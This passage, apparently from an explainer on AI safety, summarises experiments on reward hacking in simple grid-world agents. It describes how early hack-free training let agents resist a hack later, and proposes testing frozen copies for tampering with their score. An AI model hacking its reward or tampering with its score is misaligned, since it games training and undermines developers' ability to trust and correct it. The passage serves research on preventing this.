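Experiments by Opryshko and colleagues suggest that protection and values can support each other. In a grid task about moving a box, agents that used the researchers' method with no earlier training hacked as much as ordinary agents. But when agents first trained for 300 steps in a version where the hack was impossible, every one of them resisted it once it became available, although most had not yet learned the best way to do the safe task. A short period without access to the hack was enough for the agents to form an estimate of reward that they could later use to reject it.

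The ordinary agents in the main comparison had the same safe start as the agents that resisted hacking, but they learned to hack once they could. Early training alone did not protect them while every new reward could still change their values. The resistant agents also had a check on what they learned that applied their earlier values before a new reward could alter them.

These agents were far simpler than a language model, and their "values" were only estimates of reward. A language model's values come from many kinds of training, and it is hard to create a version of the world with no opportunities to hack. Still, developers can block known hacks at the start of training, when the agent's values are weakest, and check each new environment for faults before using it.

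A drawback of keeping the reward channel closed is that developers don't find out what the agent would do if it were open. They can test this by giving copies of the agent with fixed weights apparent access to their score, and keeping the results out of training. If a copy tampers with its score, developers should look for what taught the agent to do so instead of just penalising it on the same test.
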